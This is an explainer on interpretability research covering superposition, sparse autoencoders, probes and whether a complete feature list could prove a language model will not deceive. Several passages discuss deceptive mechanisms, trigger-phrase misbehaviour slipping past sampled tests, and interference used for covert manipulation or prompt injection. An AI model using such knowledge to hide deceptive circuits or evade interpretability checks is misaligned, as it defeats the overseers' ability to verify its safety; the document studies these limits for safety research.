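# Can interpretability support safety guarantees when superposition hides features?

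## What are features, superposition and sparse autoencoders?

Interpretability research studies what neural networks represent and compute internally. Much of the field now works on language models, which are networks that predict text. A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Anyone with access to the model's internals can record activations exactly, but the numbers have no labels to show what they represent.

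Some researchers hope that reading a network's activations could one day support a safety guarantee, meaning a claim that a stated behaviour will not occur, or will occur below a stated rate, over a stated range of inputs. Whether this is possible depends partly on how the network stores information in its activations and how much of that information current tools can recover.

### Features, directions and neurons

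The usual unit of analysis is the feature, a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents. "This text is in French" is a plausible example. Features are harder to define precisely. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which would exclude anything a network has learned that people have not. They chose the third as their working definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admit it is slightly circular.

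Most researchers assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, which has one axis for each number in the activation. If n features have directions W₁ to Wₙ and values x₁ to xₙ, the activation is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ. The best-known evidence for this assumption comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". There is also a practical reason to expect features to be directions. Most of the arithmetic in a network is linear, and a later layer can pick up a feature stored along a direction in a single step, by taking a dot product. The assumption has known exceptions, such as the days of the week, which networks can represent as points on a circle.

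A neuron is one coordinate of an activation, in a layer that applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. This distinguishes the coordinate axes from other directions and may make features more likely to line up with them. Sometimes they do, as when a neuron in an image model responds only to curves. Often they don't, and a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several apparently unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

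Superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions, is one explanation for polysemantic neurons, but not the only one. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example without superposition. If two features lie along two neuron axes and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost.

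Bricken and colleagues give another example, in which a single neuron is either on or off and four mutually exclusive features each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. A polysemantic neuron shows that neurons are the wrong unit for interpreting that layer, but not how many features the layer holds.

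### The toy model

In a space of m dimensions, at most m directions can be at right angles to one another. If the directions need only be nearly at right angles, the number that fit grows exponentially with m. But features whose directions overlap cause interference, meaning that one active feature produces a false reading on another.

Elhage and colleagues built a small network to find out when training would accept that cost. They generated n artificial features, so that the right answer was known in advance. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the n values into m dimensions, with n larger than m, and then tries to read them back:

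h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of feature values and h is the activation. W is a matrix with m rows and n columns, and column i is the direction of feature i. Multiplying Wᵀ by h takes the dot product of h with every feature direction, which gives one number per feature. The bias b shifts each number by a fixed amount, and the ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared difference between x and x', weighted by each feature's importance.

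With two dimensions for five features of differing importance, the network stored more features as sparsity increased. When the features were dense, it stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

Shi and colleagues show why sparsity makes the trade worthwhile with an even smaller case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. One option is to store the first feature and always read the second as 0. This is wrong whenever the second feature is active, so the expected squared error is p. The other option is to point the features in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂, and to read a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second.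 This is exactly right unless both features are active, in which case they cancel and both are read as 0. The expected squared error is then 2p². With p at 5%, the error is 0.05 for ignoring a feature and 0.005 for sharing the dimension.

Sharing is better in this comparison whenever p is below one half. (Reading the ignored feature as its average instead of 0 is a somewhat better baseline, and lowers the threshold to one third.) In general, the benefit of storing an extra feature grows with how often the feature occurs, while the harm from sharing depends mostly on how often features occur together. As features become rarer, the harm shrinks much faster than the benefit.

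This requires the ReLU. A linear readout of the same two features recovers at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, because it cannot suppress the negative reading that one feature causes on the other. In the linear version of the toy model, representing more features than there are dimensions never reduces the loss.

The number of features that can be active at once is also limited. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) analyse the same formula for features that are either on or off. They prove that, for suitably spread directions and randomly chosen active features, the readout very probably identifies which features are on if the expected number is at most of order m/log n. For the most evenly spread sets of directions, guaranteeing this for every possible combination of active features lowers the permitted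 number to order √m.

### Five features in two dimensions

In the pentagon, the directions of five features, A to E, each have length 1 and are spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. Neighbouring directions have a dot product of cos 72° ≈ 0.309, and directions two places apart have a dot product of cos 144° ≈ −0.809.

Suppose only A is active, with value 1. The raw readings of its neighbours, B and E, are 0.309 although neither is present. C and D have negative readings, which the ReLU sets to zero. A bias of −0.309 brings the readings of B and E to zero.

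| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A active: raw reading | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| After bias and ReLU | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C active: raw reading | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| After bias and ReLU | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bias also lowers the reading of A to 0.691. Training can correct this by making the directions longer. A length of about 1.2, with a bias of about −0.447, restores A to 1 and keeps the others at zero. Elhage and colleagues saw this adjustment in their trained pentagons, which do not lie exactly on the unit circle.

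Now suppose A and C are both active. B is next to both, so it picks up 0.309 from each, for a total of 0.618. The same bias is too small to cancel this, so B appears to be active. A and C partly cancel each other, and their readings end up at zero. The readout therefore shows only B, which is inactive.

No readout could fix this, because "A and C fully on" and "B on at 0.618" produce the same activation. The directions of A and C add up to 0.618 times the direction of B. But if A and B are active together, the original bias leaves both at 1 and the other three features at zero. Five of the ten possible pairs are neighbours like A and B, and the other five fail as A and C do.

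How much this matters depends on how often it happens. Elhage and colleagues obtained a regular pentagon with five equally important features, each active 5% of the time. At that rate, about 77% of inputs have no active feature, 20% have one and 2.3% have two or more. If each feature were active half the time, 81% of inputs would have two or more, and the pentagon would be a poor choice. Average error can therefore be low even when particular combinations of features are badly misread, which worries people who want to make safety claims. Whether real language models behave like this toy model is a separate, empirical question.

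### Sparse autoencoders

In the toy model, the experimenters know the features and can inspect W, but in a trained language model they have only the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network meant to recover the features from those activations. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list, called the dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent rather than a feature, because it may or may not match a feature of the model.

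An ordinary autoencoder passes its input through a narrow middle layer and so learns a compressed version of it. As *Position* (2025), a paper on using sparse autoencoders to discover unknowns, explains in its primer, the sparse kind may have a middle layer wider than the input, but only a few of its entries can be nonzero at a time. The standard form has two steps:

z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_enc)

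ĥ = W_dec z + b_pre

The encoder first takes an activation h and computes a strength for every latent. Most of these strengths are zero. The decoder then multiplies each active latent's direction (a column of W_dec) by its strength and adds the results to get the reconstruction ĥ. The encoder has the same form as the toy model's readout, apart from the extra bias, but the SAE has to learn the directions as well as the values.

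Bricken and colleagues chose this fairly weak method over more powerful ones partly because recovering sparse values exactly is computationally very hard, and a strong enough algorithm might extract features that the language model itself cannot read.

Training has to encourage sparsity. The original method minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the total strength of the latents. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The penalty also shrinks the strengths of the active latents. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped the penalty and fixed the number of active latents instead. Their TopK encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero.

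Dictionaries can be very large. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4, and about 7% of those latents were dead, meaning they had stopped activating. Researchers choose the dictionary's size before training, so the number of latents is not a count of the model's features.

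For each token, the SAE gives a short list of active latents and their strengths, but doesn't name them. To name a latent, a person or another model looks at the texts on which it is most active and proposes a description, which can easily be too broad. For example, Gao and colleagues mention a latent that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the description "stop" still earned a high score. After naming latents, researchers can look for circuits, which are sets of features and the connections between them that together compute something.

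The reconstruction error, h − ĥ, is the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reproduce. It is a vector with the same number of dimensions as the activation, and the SAE does not describe it. It may include noise, as well as features that are missing from the dictionary.

The common summary of its size is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (sum of ‖h − ĥ‖² over all tokens) / (sum of ‖h − h̄‖² over all tokens)

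where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and, as *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) points out for the equivalent error measure, a reconstruction can be worse than that.

The score measures only how much of the activation variance a dictionary explains, and it is easy to overinterpret. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens contributes almost nothing to the total variance, so a dictionary can omit it and score almost as well. A single direction can also account for most of the total. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports SAEs for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of activation variance overall, but leave unexplained 33% of the variance outside the one direction along which activations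 vary most.

A good reconstruction does not show that the latents are meaningful. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent at a time, by having an entry for every possible activation, but we would learn nothing about the model's structure from it.

### Probes

To train a probe, a researcher first chooses a property, such as whether a text is in French, and collects activations from examples with and without it. The probe is a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates followed by a threshold, trained to separate the two groups. It can then check new activations for the property with little computation.

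A dictionary can be learned without labels and can find features that nobody thought to look for. Training a probe on labelled examples targets a chosen concept directly, but limits the probe to concepts that somebody has already named. The two methods can also be combined. For example, Gao and colleagues tested their dictionaries on 61 labelled classification tasks by checking how well the best single latent predicted each label.

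A successful probe shows that the property can be read from the activation, but not that the model uses it. Many properties can be read even from networks with random, untrained weights. To test whether the model uses the property, researchers have to intervene. Shi and colleagues describe experiments that disabled a single French-detecting neuron in each of two models, which raised prediction loss by 8% in the model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in the one with 6.9 billion. A failed linear probe doesn't prove that a feature is absent, because a nonlinear probe can sometimes recover a feature that a linear one reads poorly.

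## Why does superposition threaten claims that a model will not do harm?

Probes offer little protection against harmful behaviour that nobody has thought to look for. Elhage and colleagues propose a more general approach in a section of their paper called "The Strategic Picture of Superposition". If researchers could identify every feature of a model, they could make statements about all of them at once, which would be a large step towards showing that certain kinds of circuit do not exist. A complete list of features would also help with unanticipated problems, since it would in a sense cover everything the network does. Superposition threatens this plan because it makes the features hard to list.

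### The argument

Testing alone cannot show that a model will never deceive its users. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, and developers can test only a tiny fraction of them. But the model is finite, and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same for every input. A statement about every part of the model that could produce deception would therefore apply to all of these texts, including untested ones.

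The argument from superposition has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To rule out a behaviour on every input, researchers need a statement about all of the units with which the model computes.
2. Those units are features.
3. Superposition prevents researchers from listing all of the features.
4. Therefore, researchers cannot make the statement, and cannot rule out the behaviour.

The conclusion concerns what anyone can show, not what the model will do. A model with millions of unlisted features may be perfectly harmless.

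In this form, the argument is also stronger than what Elhage and colleagues claim. They call a full list of features a promising tool but don't claim it is the only way, and they admit that it is unclear how to show that a model will never do something. Premise 1 would fail if somebody could prove a limit on a model's outputs without identifying its features. Premise 3 depends on current methods and assumes that real language models use superposition heavily. The paper discusses three ways around the problem: training models without superposition, recovering the feature directions after training, or combining the two.

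### Finding features one at a time

In a layer where each neuron responds to a single feature, a list of the neurons is a list of the features. Elhage and colleagues cite neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image model, as an example. A researcher can go through such neurons one by one and know when the list is complete.

If the features do not line up with neurons but are still at right angles to one another, they are harder to find, but a researcher can still find them all. Once she has found one feature, whose direction w has length 1, she can remove that direction from every activation h by replacing h with h − (h·w)w. This leaves the other features untouched, because they are at right angles to w, and makes them easier to find. Each round removes one dimension, so in m dimensions she will have every feature after at most m rounds. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the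 Gram–Schmidt process, a standard procedure in linear algebra.

With superposition, the same procedure destroys information. In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, removing the direction of A leaves all the activations on a single line. B and C point one way along it, with lengths of 0.951 and 0.588, while E and D point the other way with those same lengths. Before the removal, "C fully on" and "B on at 0.618" produced different activations, but now they leave the same remainder. If the researcher then removes a second direction, nothing is left, and she has found at most two of the five features.

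The procedure can never find more than m directions, because each one uses up a dimension. In the layer of 512 neurons that Bricken and colleagues studied, it would stop after 512 rounds however many features the layer held. The researcher would not notice the failure, because the remainder would also be empty if the procedure had found every feature. A sparse autoencoder learns all its directions together instead of removing them one at a time, but its designers choose the number of latents beforehand, so it doesn't show when every feature has been found either.

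Conversely, if researchers had the full list of feature directions, they could use compressed sensing, a family of methods for recovering many values from fewer measurements when most of the values are zero. With high probability, this would "unfold" each activation into the activation of a larger model without superposition. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat listing the features and unfolding the activations as equivalent, and call any method that achieves them a "solution to superposition".

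The qualification "with high probability" matters for a safety guarantee because the exceptions could include the most important inputs. As with A and C in the pentagon, we cannot always tell which features are active, even with a complete list of directions.

### Enumerative safety

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) calls enumerative safety an "ambitious dream" of the field and credits Elhage and colleagues with the idea. The paper defines the aim as explaining a model's computations through a complete list of its features, and so guaranteeing that the model will not behave dangerously, for example by deceiving people.

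*Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) later described a stricter way to use the list. Researchers could call a model safe if all of its features are safe and desirable for the task, and unsafe if any feature is known to be harmful or has unknown behaviour. Checking every feature would take a great deal of work. Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary had 16 million latents, and one person spending a minute on each would need about 30 years without a break.

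*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) restates the idea as a long-term goal of supporting claims such as "a model will never lie". Olah points out that machine learning usually deals with average performance over some distribution of inputs. A safety claim concerns the worst case, including inputs unlike any in training. Olah suggests that the task may be slightly easier if only "deliberate" failures matter, although he does not know how to define those. If researchers had a complete set of features, they might be able to enumerate over it and so talk about all of the model's behaviour.

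The essay calls the idea vague and highly speculative, and says the research direction has a significant chance of failing. It would require a solution to superposition and a way to handle the large number of features. Olah's main hope for handling so many features is that they come in families. For instance, some neurons in language models appear to respond to a particular token in a particular language, so a researcher might understand the whole family by those two variables instead of studying each member. This would leave less to check, but a harmful feature that belonged to no family would still need to be checked individually. Another option is to have AI systems do the checking, but then people would have to trust one AI system to audit another.

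### Four kinds of claim

How much an incomplete list of features matters depends on what someone wants to claim. At least four claims are common in discussions of interpretability and safety, and people easily confuse them.

| Claim | Example | Can unlisted features defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| This mechanism is present | The model contains a circuit that makes it flatter users | No |
| No such mechanism exists | Nothing in the model would make it deceive users | Yes |
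| The behaviour is rarer than a stated rate | The model deceives users in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations | Not if the evidence comes from suitable tests |
| A known mechanism plays no part in a given decision | The model's representation of an applicant's gender did not affect this recommendation | Only if they belong to that mechanism or can replace it |

To show that a mechanism is present, researchers need only find it and confirm by intervention that it does what they think. They don't need to examine the rest of the model. They can still be wrong about how the mechanism works, even in small networks that researchers have studied closely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how one team explained the algorithm that such networks learn for group operations, a generalisation of arithmetic operations such as addition. A second team argued that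 this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third team then found both incomplete.

An analysis that covers only part of a model can't establish that something is absent from it. Barez and colleagues imagine an analysis that finds no deception circuit after examining 30% of a model's computations. The circuit may be in the other 70%. As a rough illustration, suppose there was a 10% chance beforehand that the model contained one such circuit, equally likely to be anywhere in its computations, and that the analysis would certainly have recognised it in the part examined. Finding nothing then lowers the probability only to 0.07/0.97, or about 7.2%. If the analysis had covered 99% of the computations, the probability would fall to about 0.11%.

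So an incomplete search can provide strong evidence that a harmful circuit is absent, but not a guarantee, and even that evidence depends on generous assumptions. It assumes that the circuit is equally likely to be anywhere in the model, which is false if the circuit relies on rare features and the analysis tends to miss them. The share of computations examined is also hard to measure in practice (Barez and colleagues assume it for their example), and researchers can miss a mechanism in a part they have examined. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on structured arguments that an AI system is safe, rates interpretability arguments as potentially strong but very difficult to make strong in practice. Such an argument has to rule out dangerous reasoning anywhere in the model, and the tools may not have a high enough resolution to detect it.

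Barez and colleagues recommend stating the limits of the search in the claim itself. For example, researchers might report that they found no deception circuit among the components and connections in the top 10% by estimated influence. They can support that claim, but not the broader claim that there is no deception circuit.

Claims about rates do not require a list of features. If a developer samples 30,000 conversations at random from those the model will have, and finds no deception in any of them, then the true rate is below 1 in 10,000 with about 95% confidence. This assumes that the developer can recognise deception and that the sample resembles actual use. The second assumption is a weakness, because a model that misbehaves only when it sees a particular phrase will pass if nobody in the sample uses the phrase. Tests for very low rates also need very large samples. Showing that a behaviour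 occurs less than once in a billion conversations would take about 3 billion of them.

The claim that a known mechanism plays no part in a decision is much narrower. Researchers can test it by disabling the mechanism, running the model again on the same input and seeing whether the decision changes. They don't need to know what every other feature does, only the whole mechanism and whether anything else can take over its role. Barez and colleagues warn that a circuit may be enough to explain the behaviour on test examples while omitting redundant pathways. If disabling one pathway causes another to take over, the decision may stay the same even though the first pathway was responsible for it.

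Interference can also make the test err in the opposite direction. In the pentagon, deleting A's direction reduces the raw reading of B from 1 to about 0.905 even when only B is active. If that reduction changes the model's decision, a researcher might wrongly conclude that A played a part. This error is less dangerous for a claim that the mechanism played no part, because it produces a false alarm.

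### Why a complete list would not be enough

Even if researchers solved superposition and had every feature, correctly labelled, they would be unlikely to show that a model is safe by checking that it has no feature such as "deceiving the user". A language model has to represent deception to understand fraud, fiction and diplomacy. Elhage and colleagues say in a footnote that they expect any model that needs to represent the world to represent unsavoury behaviour as well.

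Models may even need features that represent harmful content in order to behave well, since a model could hardly refuse a request for bomb-making instructions if it could not recognise one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which applied sparse autoencoders to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, identified features that contribute to the model's refusals of harmful requests. The paper says that many of its features are plausibly useful for safety, but that it does not show that any of them actually are. It adds that a satisfactory analysis would probably require understanding the circuits in which the features take part.

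Elhage and colleagues reformulate their own claim. Researchers might say that no deception feature participates in circuits X, Y and Z, rather than that no deception feature exists. The paper does not specify the circuits, but an obvious candidate would be whatever circuit determines what the model tells a user about its own actions. Excluding deception features from every circuit that selects words would be too strict, because a model should use them when writing a story about a con artist.

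This is a better claim, but supporting it takes much more than a list. Somebody has to identify the relevant circuits, show that they are complete and trace what feeds into them. The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of features. A dictionary of 16 million latents contains about 128 trillion pairs, although the latents in most pairs presumably have little to do with each other. Circuits can also involve more than two features and span several layers.

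Labels are a further problem because harmless features can combine into something harmful. Suppose a model has features for "the user cannot check this", "the true answer is unwelcome" and "agree with the user". Each has ordinary uses, but a circuit that tells people what they want to hear whenever the first two are active would be a mechanism for deception. Barez and colleagues describe a related mistake, in which a safety team examines the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds that none causes deception, and concludes that the model is safer. Features the team skipped because their descriptions seemed innocent may still contribute to deceptive behaviour. The rule in *Securing the Future of GenAI* that a model is safe if each of its features is safe does not exclude harmful combinations, even when the list of features is complete.

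Premise 2, that features are the units with which the model computes, faces a deeper objection. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a post by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, argues that a system can pursue a goal without representing it anywhere. Many organisms behave as though they were trying to maximise their reproductive success, but they do so through many separate behaviours, and nothing inside a bacterium represents the goal. The post calls such goals tacit, a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

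The post's other example is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. If AlphaZero prefers a move because a deep search gave it a better expected result, there may be no feature that represents the reason, so a researcher could list every feature of the network without finding it. The author uses the example only to prove that tacit computation is possible, and would be surprised to find a literal search of this kind inside a language model's weights.

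The circuits version of the claim partly answers this objection. A tacit goal still has to act through the model's computations, so a full account of those computations would include whatever produces the behaviour. But researchers would have to recognise the goal in the combined effect of many parts, none of which they could label as deceptive, so checking a list of parts one by one would not be enough. The post also expresses doubt that people can understand every feature on its own, or even that there is one natural way to divide a model into features.

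Finding features can still be useful. The post distinguishes between looking for examples of worrying behaviour and trying to give exhaustive guarantees, and its objections apply mainly to guarantees. If a model represents a harmful goal explicitly, finding that representation would be valuable even if not all harmful goals are represented that way.

### Why a complete list may not be necessary

Some useful safety claims are narrower than "this model will never do harm". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes the strong claim that no mechanism would cause a model to deliberately behave undesirably from weaker claims about specific behaviours, and suggests that the weaker claims may be feasible sooner. For example, if researchers recognised that a network has no mechanisms relating to bioweapons, they might predict that it probably cannot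 explain how to make them.

However, Sharkey and colleagues assume in this example that researchers have identified all of the network's components, and suggest only that basic descriptions of them might then be good enough. A model that helps with ordinary tasks needs to know what deception is, but most such models could do without detailed knowledge of bioweapons. The absence of bioweapons features would therefore be both achievable and informative. It would not be conclusive, because a capable model might work out dangerous instructions from general knowledge of biology.

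Sharkey and colleagues also describe uses that require a much less complete understanding of a model. To monitor a model for one kind of behaviour, researchers may only have to understand it on a narrow range of tasks. To evaluate it, they may only need descriptions of the components that are active when it behaves in a concerning way. Even crude descriptions can help. It may be hard to separate features that recognise deception from mechanisms that cause it, but a method that flags both will sometimes catch the mechanisms, though it will also raise false alarms. These uses mostly involve finding problems, which doesn't require a complete list of features.

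Researchers can also support a narrow claim of absence while leaving most of the model's features unlisted, if they can limit the effect of everything they have not understood. Suppose they have identified the components that matter for one task, and can show that the rest of the model changes the output on at most 0.1% of the task's inputs. If the components they understand never produce the harmful behaviour on the task's inputs, then the behaviour occurs on at most 0.1% of them. A small average reconstruction error does not provide a reliable limit of this kind.

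Examining only a place through which every decision must pass, such as the final layer, would take less work but may only show which action the model has chosen. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* observes about AlphaZero that a variable that records a decision need not represent the reasons for it, and that anyone can learn the decision by watching what the system does. To predict what a model will do on untested inputs, researchers have to understand the computation that produces its decisions.

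## Do real language models store features in superposition?

Real language models probably store features in superposition, but nobody knows how heavily they rely on it. The evidence is indirect because, unlike the toy model, they have no known set of features to check against.

The answer also depends on what counts as superposition. Shi and colleagues require that the feature directions overlap and that a single decoder (a rule for turning an activation back into feature values) can recover each feature to within a stated error. If the directions overlapped but nothing could recover the features, the network would simply have lost information.

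### Evidence for superposition

Polysemantic neurons gave researchers an early reason to suspect superposition, but they can arise without it, as the example of rotated features showed. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes two other ways this can happen: the network may represent a feature nonlinearly, or it may build its representations by composition, without separate features. For example, a network could represent a thousand colours with three numbers, for the amounts of red, green and blue. A neuron that tracked red would respond to tomatoes, plums and salmon, but the network would be storing three properties rather than a thousand.

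A simple count is more persuasive. GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The vector that passes from layer to layer has only 1,600 dimensions, yet the model can tell the tokens apart. If each token is a feature, the model stores about 30 features per dimension before it has computed anything. Composition could again explain this without superposition, since the model might represent a token by its spelling, language and grammatical role instead of as its own feature.

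Dictionaries provide more direct evidence, because they find more directions than there are dimensions, and some are clearly usable. Anthropic's researchers found millions of directions in a single layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Amplifying it made the model mention the bridge even when it was irrelevant, as Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) recounts. Dictionaries can also find features that inspecting neurons misses. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), a study of an image model, reports additional curve detectors that fill gaps in the known set, and latents that split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts.

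This evidence is also limited. Researchers choose the number of latents, so that number alone proves nothing. High evaluation scores can also mislead. Shi and colleagues cite experiments on sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values. These scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Interventions such as the Golden Gate experiment are more convincing, but each one tests a single direction.

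Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, try to measure the amount of superposition in a layer. They train a sparse autoencoder and calculate each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation strength. They then compute the number of "effective features", F, from the entropy of these shares, and divide it by the number of neurons, N:

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

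ψ = F/N

Suppose a layer of two neurons has four latents. If each latent has a quarter of the total, F is 4 and ψ is 2. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, F falls to about 2.6 and ψ to about 1.3. A ψ above 1 means that the layer has more effective features than neurons, so some of the features must interfere with each other.

The measure correlated strongly with the known correct values in toy models (r = 0.94). In Pythia-70M, a small language model, superposition peaked in the early layers and then declined. Networks trained on algorithmic tasks had ψ at or below 1, which Bereska and colleagues attribute to inputs that are not sparse. Superposition therefore seems to depend on the task, which is consistent with the toy model. But the measure's accuracy depends on the dictionary used to compute it. If a dictionary splits one feature into several latents, F rises even though the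 network hasn't changed.

### Adversarial examples and shared interference

Several researchers have proposed that superposition also explains adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err. Shi and colleagues cite Gorton and Lewis (2025) as one example. The proposed mechanism is interference. If many features overlap slightly with a target feature, an attacker can nudge all of them in the right direction, and the small errors in the target feature's reading add up.

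This theory predicts that adversarial training, which means training a network on such altered inputs, reduces superposition. Bereska and colleagues tested the prediction on image classifiers, and it often failed. When the task was simple and the network had ample capacity, adversarial training could increase both the number of effective features and the network's robustness. With harder tasks or less capacity, the number of effective features fell. These results count against the simple theory that superposition causes vulnerability, but they don't show that superposition is absent. They also provide little evidence about language models, because the adversarial training experiments didn't include any.

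Interference has been easier to demonstrate directly in language models. In *Signal in the Noise*, an ICLR 2026 poster, Gong, Lai and colleagues looked for pairs of dictionary latents that have unrelated meanings but interfere strongly. In one example, they gave a model the prompt "After trying the new recipe, my brother absolutely" and pushed its activations along a "Beethoven" direction to see how this affected the next word. They report that these patterns of interference transfer across models with different architectures and training.

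The transfer is evidence of real interference, but it also suggests that networks don't pack unrelated features together arbitrarily. If they did, we would not expect two separately trained models to overlap the same pairs. Gong and colleagues conclude that the structure is not random and reflects stable associations that people can't fully understand. Models usually fail to recognise these associations when asked about them.

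Gong and colleagues report that attackers can also use interference to manipulate a model covertly, including through prompt injection, which places instructions in text that the model reads. Since the patterns transfer between models, an attacker might look for them in a model with public weights and then try them on one with secret weights.

### How many features could a layer hold?

Mathematical results give the number of dimensions that a given number of features would need, though not the number of features that a real model has. Suppose there are m features, at most k of them are active at once, and the layer has d dimensions. (The toy model used m for dimensions, but the papers on capacity use it for features.) Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, analyses features whose directions are random vectors of length 1. A linear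 decoder reads feature i by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction, aᵢ:

reading of i = xᵢ + Σ xⱼ(aᵢ · aⱼ)

The sum runs over the other active features and is the interference.

Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√d in size, or 0.01 with 10,000 dimensions. If 100 features are active with value 1, their contributions to another feature's reading have mixed signs and mostly cancel. The total is typically about √100 × 0.01 = 0.1, which is easy to distinguish from a true value of 1.

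However, the decoder has to read all m features, and among 10 million readings a few will have unusually large errors. The largest error among m random readings exceeds the typical error by a factor of order √(log m). To keep √(k/d) × √(log m) below a fixed tolerance, d must be of order k log m.

A guarantee over every input cannot rely on interference cancelling out, because someone could choose the 100 active features so that they all raise the same reading. At 0.01 each, they add up to 1, which makes the decoder's output show an absent feature as fully present. The 100 most harmful of the 10 million features would contribute about 0.045 each, for a total of 4.5. In the worst case, interference grows in proportion to k instead of √k, so the number of dimensions needed grows with k².

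| What the decoder must recover | Dimensions needed (order of magnitude) | For m = 10 million, k = 100, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| A typical input, with a linear decoder | k log m | about 1,600 |
| Every input, with a linear decoder | k² log m | about 161,000 |
| Every input, with a suitable nonlinear decoder | k log(m/k) | about 1,150 |

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) derived the worst-case figure for linear decoders and, as Vompa reports, proved that it is close to the best possible. Any arrangement of directions, with any linear decoder, needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) × log(m/k) dimensions, or about 25,000 in this example. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a similar gap between typical and worst cases in the toy model.

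The constants also matter. Without noise, Vompa's bound is roughly d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ), where ε is the largest error allowed in any reading and δ is the permitted chance of failure. If ε is 0.5, just enough to tell 1 from 0, and δ is 1%, the bound gives about 17,000 dimensions instead of 1,600. The bound is conservative, so somewhat fewer dimensions would be enough, but we shouldn't conclude that a layer with 1,600 dimensions can comfortably hold 10 million features.

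"Typical" also needs care. Vompa proves that, for any set of active features fixed in advance, most random choices of directions work. So with most choices of directions, most sets of active features work, but the result does not identify the exceptions. A trained model's directions are also not random. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which may have similar directions because they usually occur together. This overlap normally helps, but when a model reads about Christmas in July, it has to recover "Christmas" without "December".

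Accurate readings on test inputs are not enough to support a worst-case claim, because an attacker can search for combinations of features on which the readings fail. A safety guarantee that depends on reading features linearly either needs far more dimensions or has to exclude some inputs.

Nonlinear decoders, such as those used in compressed sensing, avoid the k² scaling by fitting the whole activation with a few features instead of reading each feature separately. But they need the list of feature directions, which researchers don't have for a language model. A standard sparse autoencoder doesn't help, because its encoder makes a single linear reading and then applies a function such as ReLU, which does not raise the limit. Vompa points out that transformers, the networks behind most language models, can in principle decode nonlinearly in steps. A model could therefore pack features more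 densely than a standard sparse autoencoder can read, though nobody has shown that real models do this.

### The case that neurons are already clean

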